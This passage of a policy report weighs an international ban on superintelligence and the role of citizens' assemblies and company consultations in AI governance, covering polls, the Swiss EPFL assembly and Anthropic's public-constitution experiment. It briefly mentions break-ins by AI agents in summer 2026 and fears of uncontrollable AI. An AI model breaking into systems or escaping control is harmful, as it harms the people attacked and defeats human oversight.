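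Drafters could limit the danger by making the body's powers expire unless members renewed them, letting a court review its decisions, and separating the people who inspect from those who punish. ControlAI's bill includes a modest domestic version of the expiry rule. A minister's emergency order would last at most six months, and any renewal would require reasons laid before Parliament.

Such limits also weaken the ban. A country that can leave easily can prepare in secret to build superintelligence and then withdraw. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, requires only three months' notice. A treaty that nobody can leave would protect better against superintelligence but be more dangerous in the wrong hands. The right balance depends on how likely one thinks superintelligence is to kill everyone, and governments disagree about that.

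### Opposition to a ban

Some opponents doubt the risk. Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a hoax, and told the UN in September that artificial intelligence would be renamed "super intelligence". Others accept that there are risks but expect a ban to do more harm than good. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, calls banning advances in AI a "profound mistake" because better systems could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families.

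Whether a ban would save lives overall depends on the size of the risk. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent a million deaths a year and that a ban delayed it by ten years. Ten million people would then die whom AI would have saved. If the ban also removed a 1% chance that AI would kill all eight billion people, it would save 80 million lives on average. If it removed only a 0.1% chance, it would save eight million, fewer than would die because of the delay. The break-even chance is about 0.125%, far below the figure of more than 10% that Hubinger gave.

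The calculation may overstate how much risk the ban would remove, because rivals might ignore it. It may also overstate how many lives the ban would lose, because developers could go on using today's AI for medicine, and some of the million lives might be saved without superintelligence. Miotti relies on this second point and says that AI for science, defence and the economy should continue. ITIF's objection is therefore stronger against the pause in the American bill, which would stop all new work on large models, than against a narrow ban.

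Opponents also fear that China would keep developing superintelligence after an American ban. This is a serious objection to a ban by the United States alone, but not to a joint ban. Sanders accepts that avoiding the most dangerous AI would ultimately require cooperation with China.

### What the public thinks

Many people support a ban in polls. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, and 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. In a January 2025 YouGov poll for ControlAI, 60% of British adults supported outlawing AI smarter than humans.

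Both sponsors campaign for a prohibition, and the American question made agreement easy, because few people will say they want something unsafe. It also grouped people who would wait for proof of safety with people who would never allow superintelligence. The results show that the public does not share the companies' ambition. They are weaker evidence of how many people would still support a ban if it meant giving up better medicines or letting another country get ahead.

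Public opinion on AI varies between countries. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with only 16% in South Korea. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos warns that its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the general population.

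Neither survey asked about superintelligence, and a person can like translation software and still fear a system that nobody can control. Both surveys also predate the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026, which may have changed people's minds. But they suggest that American voters would be easier to persuade to support a ban than the Chinese public, whose government would also have to agree to it.

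## Citizens' assemblies and public input on AI

In a citizens' assembly, members of the public spend several days learning about a question before recommending what to do about it, whereas most people who answer a poll on AI have not studied the subject. Organisers choose the participants by lot, so an assembly can include people whose governments would never send them to an international meeting.

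A typical assembly has five stages:

1. The organisers invite a large number of people at random.
2. They draw the members by lot from those who accept, adjusting the odds so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, education and other ways.
3. The members hear evidence from experts and question them.
4. They discuss it in small groups, with facilitators who try to stop a few people from doing all the talking.
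5. They write recommendations and vote on them.

Ancient Athens filled most of its public offices by lot, a method also called sortition. Sortition can reach people who would never stand for election, and those chosen have no donors or voters to please. Belgium used the method for AI in early 2024, when it held the EU's presidency. Sixty randomly selected citizens met over three weekends to discuss how AI was developing in Europe, according to Connected by Data's *Options for a Global Citizens Assembly on AI*.

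### The assembly in French-speaking Switzerland

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends discussing AI at EPFL, a federal technology university in Lausanne. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 people whom the Federal Statistical Office had picked at random. Of these, 734 answered a survey, and 177 of them, or 2.5% of those invited, were willing to attend all four days. The 40 members came from this group.

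The volunteers were more educated than the other respondents and less likely to be on the political right. The organisers partly corrected for this by giving some volunteers a better chance in the draw. Graduates made up 49% of the volunteers but 37.5% of the members. A draw cannot correct for unmeasured traits, such as having free weekends or strong feelings about AI.

On the first weekend, the members agreed on rules for discussion, heard from experts and met two members of the Swiss parliament. They then listed the issues that mattered to them and voted, which left eight groups of issues. On the second weekend, they reduced these to five and wrote proposals for each. They settled the final wording together while someone edited the text on a large screen.

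The assembly produced 20 proposals. The members wanted a federal office for AI, lasting public funding for AI research, and an independent body to check whether people and companies use AI ethically. They proposed taxing providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and adapting unemployment insurance to help people change careers. Artists and writers would get a label certifying that a human made their work, and could refuse to let AI use that work. Sports clubs, scout groups and theatres would get more money so that people would keep meeting in person.

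Switzerland could do most of this without anyone else's agreement. It has less control over copyright, because a company may train a model in California on a Swiss novelist's books. The members asked for international rules as well as national ones. A tax on foreign providers would be possible but hard to apply, since officials would have to show that a particular product had destroyed particular jobs.

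None of the proposals would limit the training or release of frontier models, although 63% of the people surveyed beforehand were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The members did call in the preamble for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions on their own. They could have asked Swiss politicians to seek a treaty, but the speakers had talked mostly about how AI works and about topics such as data security and digital sovereignty. The members may also have thought that Switzerland could do little about companies in California.

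No Swiss authority was obliged to respond. When the final report came out in February 2026, the organisers planned to publicise the proposals and explore how later debates might use them. Swiss citizens have a stronger option, since anyone who collects 100,000 signatures can force a binding national vote on a constitutional change.

### Attempts at a global assembly

Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, worked with two partners on a 2024 paper that set out five designs for holding public discussions about AI worldwide. None of the designs has yet had a full trial on AI.

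| Design | Progress by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Citizens review AI summits and scientific reports | A small British panel in 2023, but no known global one |
| An independent global assembly on AI | Planned for early 2026, but campaigners were still calling for one in September |
| Separate discussions in many countries | Organisers were designing a toolkit |
| Software gathers and combines the views of very many people | Companies had run large surveys and forums |
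| Assemblies on other subjects add AI to their agenda | A permanent assembly on climate planned to do so |

The permanent Global Citizens' Assembly began in New York in September 2024, backed by Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, expected it to take up AI in early 2026, after climate change.

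Its supporters have since put more effort into a "citizens' track" for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a formal way for ordinary people's conclusions to reach the governments meeting there. They launched a similar climate track at the UN's COP30 conference, according to Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* (2026). For AI, they hope that hundreds of community assemblies will send their conclusions to the next Dialogue. At the end of July 2026, the plan had no dedicated budget, according to Connected by Data's *Tim weeknotes* (2026). In September, less than eight months before governments were due to meet in New York, the Citizens' Track on AI was still holding workshops on how to run the assemblies.

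There is plenty of local experience with public participation in decisions about AI, and Connected by Data has collected more than 80 cases. Links to people with power are mostly missing. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies asks the leaders of international forums to create "docking points", where officials would hear and consider assemblies' conclusions.

The Pro-Human Assembly, which met in Washington on 15 September 2026, was a gathering of supporters, not a citizens' assembly. Its organiser, the Future of Life Institute, describes it as a one-day meeting of more than 650 "leaders & advocates". Nearly 300 people were in the ballroom to hear Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Sanders hoped for a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to expel Chinese nationals from American laboratories.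 The event is good evidence that worry about AI crosses party lines, but it doesn't measure how many Americans share that worry.

### Public input to AI companies

AI companies have consulted far more people than any citizens' assembly has. In 2022 Meta had nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries meet in small online groups to discuss harassment on its virtual reality platform, and it later held two forums on generative AI with more than 1,000 people each. OpenAI funded ten teams in 2023 to develop ways of collecting public views. The Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore, who advised that programme, complains in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

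Over one week in 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer it had built to ask nearly 81,000 users of its model Claude, in 159 countries, how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. The users did not discuss anything with one another, and the survey left out people who did not use Claude.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, recruited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI model and judge one another's suggestions. The participants were roughly representative in age, gender, income and region. Anthropic's researchers removed duplicates, adjusted the wording and trained a research model on the result.

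The public's principles overlapped with the company's own by about half and emphasized impartiality and accessibility more. The model trained on them showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on tests of language and reasoning. This suggests that public input doesn't have to make a model worse, but not that the public would choose well on harder questions, such as how dangerous a model may be before the company must withhold it.

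The 2023 experiment had little lasting effect. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, report that Anthropic used one of the public's clauses to train a released model. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new 79-page constitution for Claude, the document that sets out how the model should behave. Landemore writes that a small internal team drafted it with help from the model and a few outside experts. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, points out that the new constitution does not mention the experiment, and accuses the company's product side of ignoring its own evidence. His accusation is slightly too harsh, because one public clause did reach a released model, but he is right about the new constitution.

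Abiri credits Anthropic with being open about its intentions but argues that openness does not give the company democratic authority. He proposes a "Public Constitutional AI", in which the public would help draft the principles that govern how companies train their models. Public bodies might interpret the principles in particular cases, and the law might require frontier developers to follow them. He presents this as one of several possible paths. The proposal would give the public much more power than a consultation does, but it would face the boundary problem, since Claude has users in dozens of countries.

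### How much power a process transfers

Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale for judging how much power a company or government has really given up. They modelled it on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the public process does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because the company or government decides alone |
| 1 | Informs the decision |
| 2 | Produces a complete decision, which stands unless the company or government changes or vetoes it under a procedure fixed beforehand |
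| 3 | Makes a binding decision |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically when some condition is met |
| 5 | Also decides when and how to hold such processes |

Anthropic's 2023 experiment was arguably at level 1, since the company chose the question and decided what to do with the answers. In relation to the Swiss government, the Swiss assembly was below level 1, because the government had not asked for its advice. Port Washington's rule on tax districts is close to level 4, since a proposal for a large district triggers a binding vote.

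Ovadya and colleagues suggest that a company could use different levels for different decisions, such as level 2 for the release of new models and level 4 for the rules on their behaviour. If a public panel then refused a release, the company could go ahead only by openly using its veto. None of the company experiments gave the public close to this much power.

A higher level is not always better, because making the result binding locks in a bad decision if the members are badly informed or an interest group has manipulated the process. But a process that stays at level 1 can become what *The Right to AI* calls "participation-washing", in which people are invited to take part but get no real power.

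### Authority without an election

Nobody elects the members of a citizens' assembly, so people can fairly ask why anyone should obey them. Within a country, a good answer is that elected politicians or voters can keep the final decision. In Ireland, for example, a citizens' assembly recommended legalising abortion, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum.

This answer does not work worldwide because there is no global parliament or electorate to approve the result. Landemore suggests that the UN could convene a global assembly, and that governments might come to respect its conclusions as they do the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce the conclusions, but a state that ignored them would damage its reputation. She also points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead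 of discarding the constitutions. But the correction often took more than a century, which would be too slow if AI could do irreversible harm within a decade.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, suggest a different role for a global assembly (Landemore 2026). They argue that a joint American and Chinese slowdown would need both inspections and a witness that both sides trusted, and they propose that an assembly independent of companies and governments be that witness. The assembly would still depend on inspectors for its facts, and members from China might not be free to contradict their government.

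### Who sets the agenda

Organisers can influence an assembly through the question they ask and the experts they invite. In Switzerland the EPFL AI Center ran the assembly, helped pay for it and supplied the main expert, Marcel Salathé. The members recommended long-term funding for AI research and named EPFL as one recipient. On average they also viewed AI more favourably at the end than at the start.

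This does not prove that anyone steered them. People often become less afraid of a technology as they learn about it, and the members chose the five issues themselves. They also rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but that is weak evidence of a balanced programme, because members cannot easily notice an argument that nobody presented. Organisers could reduce the problem by having critics and supporters of AI choose the experts together, and by letting members call their own witnesses.

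A company that ran a global consultation would have a much stronger interest in the result. Landemore still wants AI companies to start one, because only they can already reach about a billion people each. She proposes that slower, independent assemblies later check and replace the consultation's conclusions.

### A hundred people for eight billion

If organisers drew a 100-member assembly at random from the world's 8.2 billion people, a country of 10 million could expect about 0.12 members (100 × 10 million ÷ 8.2 billion). There is an 89% chance that it would have none, while India could expect about 18. The assembly would need nearly 2,500 members to have a 95% chance of including anyone from the smaller country.

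This would be a serious fault if members were meant to represent their countries. It matters less if the aim is to learn what people in general would conclude, because the accuracy of a random sample depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population. With 100 members, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, whether they come from Switzerland or from the whole world. An 80 to 20 vote would therefore be much stronger evidence of humanity's views than a 55 to 45 vote, which would be weak evidence. The calculation assumes that nearly everyone invited agrees to come, but in Switzerland very few did.

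Organisers could also include far more people. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that AI tools can now combine the results of many small discussions, so tens of thousands of people could deliberate at once. Landemore's plan begins with an AI-run consultation that could produce a draft within months. People would then discuss the draft with one another online, and local and national assemblies would lead up to a global one.

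She admits that the tools are not neutral. The Economist compared 25 frontier models with a survey of people in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's, and were sometimes more secular or individualist than those of any society on Earth. A model summarising the views of Kenyan farmers might make them sound more secular or individualist than they are, so the farmers would need a chance to read the summary and correct it.

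### Recommendations that governments can ignore

President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's Citizens' Convention on Climate "without a filter", but his government later dropped or weakened many of them. Patel and Wilson reply that more than 200 climate assemblies around the world have led to more ambitious policies. Both help to run the Global Citizens' Assembly, so they have an interest in saying this. Governments that hold such assemblies may also have been more willing to act in the first place.

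A better safeguard is for a government to commit itself before it knows the result. It could promise to answer every proposal publicly by a fixed date, or to carry out the proposals unless it gives reasons for a veto (level 2 on the scale). Governments will make such promises more readily about a narrow question than about AI in general.

According to *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an assembly could agree in advance on the limits within which officials may act in an emergency, and review afterwards whether they acted legitimately. No assembly could have met in the hours before Washington cut off Fable 5, but an earlier one could have settled when a government may withdraw a model and how soon it must explain why. If all its members had been American, though, the foreign users who lost access would still have had no part in the decision.
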